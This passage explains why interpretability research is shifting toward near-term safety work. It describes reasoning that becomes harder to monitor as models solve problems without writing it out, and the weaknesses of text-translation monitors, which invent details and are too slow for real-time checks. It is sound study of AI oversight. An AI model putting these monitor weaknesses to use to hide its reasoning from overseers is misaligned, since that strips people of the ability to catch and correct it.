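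This kind of work is now central to Anthropic's interpretability research. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that black-box monitoring may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

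This argument is about future models, so it is compatible with black-box tools doing better in AuditBench. It does not show that white-box tools will stay reliable when black-box tools fail, and the results on AuditBench's hardest models give some reason to doubt that they will.

According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. Natural language autoencoders, for example, sometimes invent details, such as a phrase that does not appear in the conversation, and a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than a false quotation. They also generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, so applying them to every token of a long transcript is impractical. During an audit, researchers can look for themes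 that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means, but a monitor deciding whether to stop a model mid-task has much less time to check.
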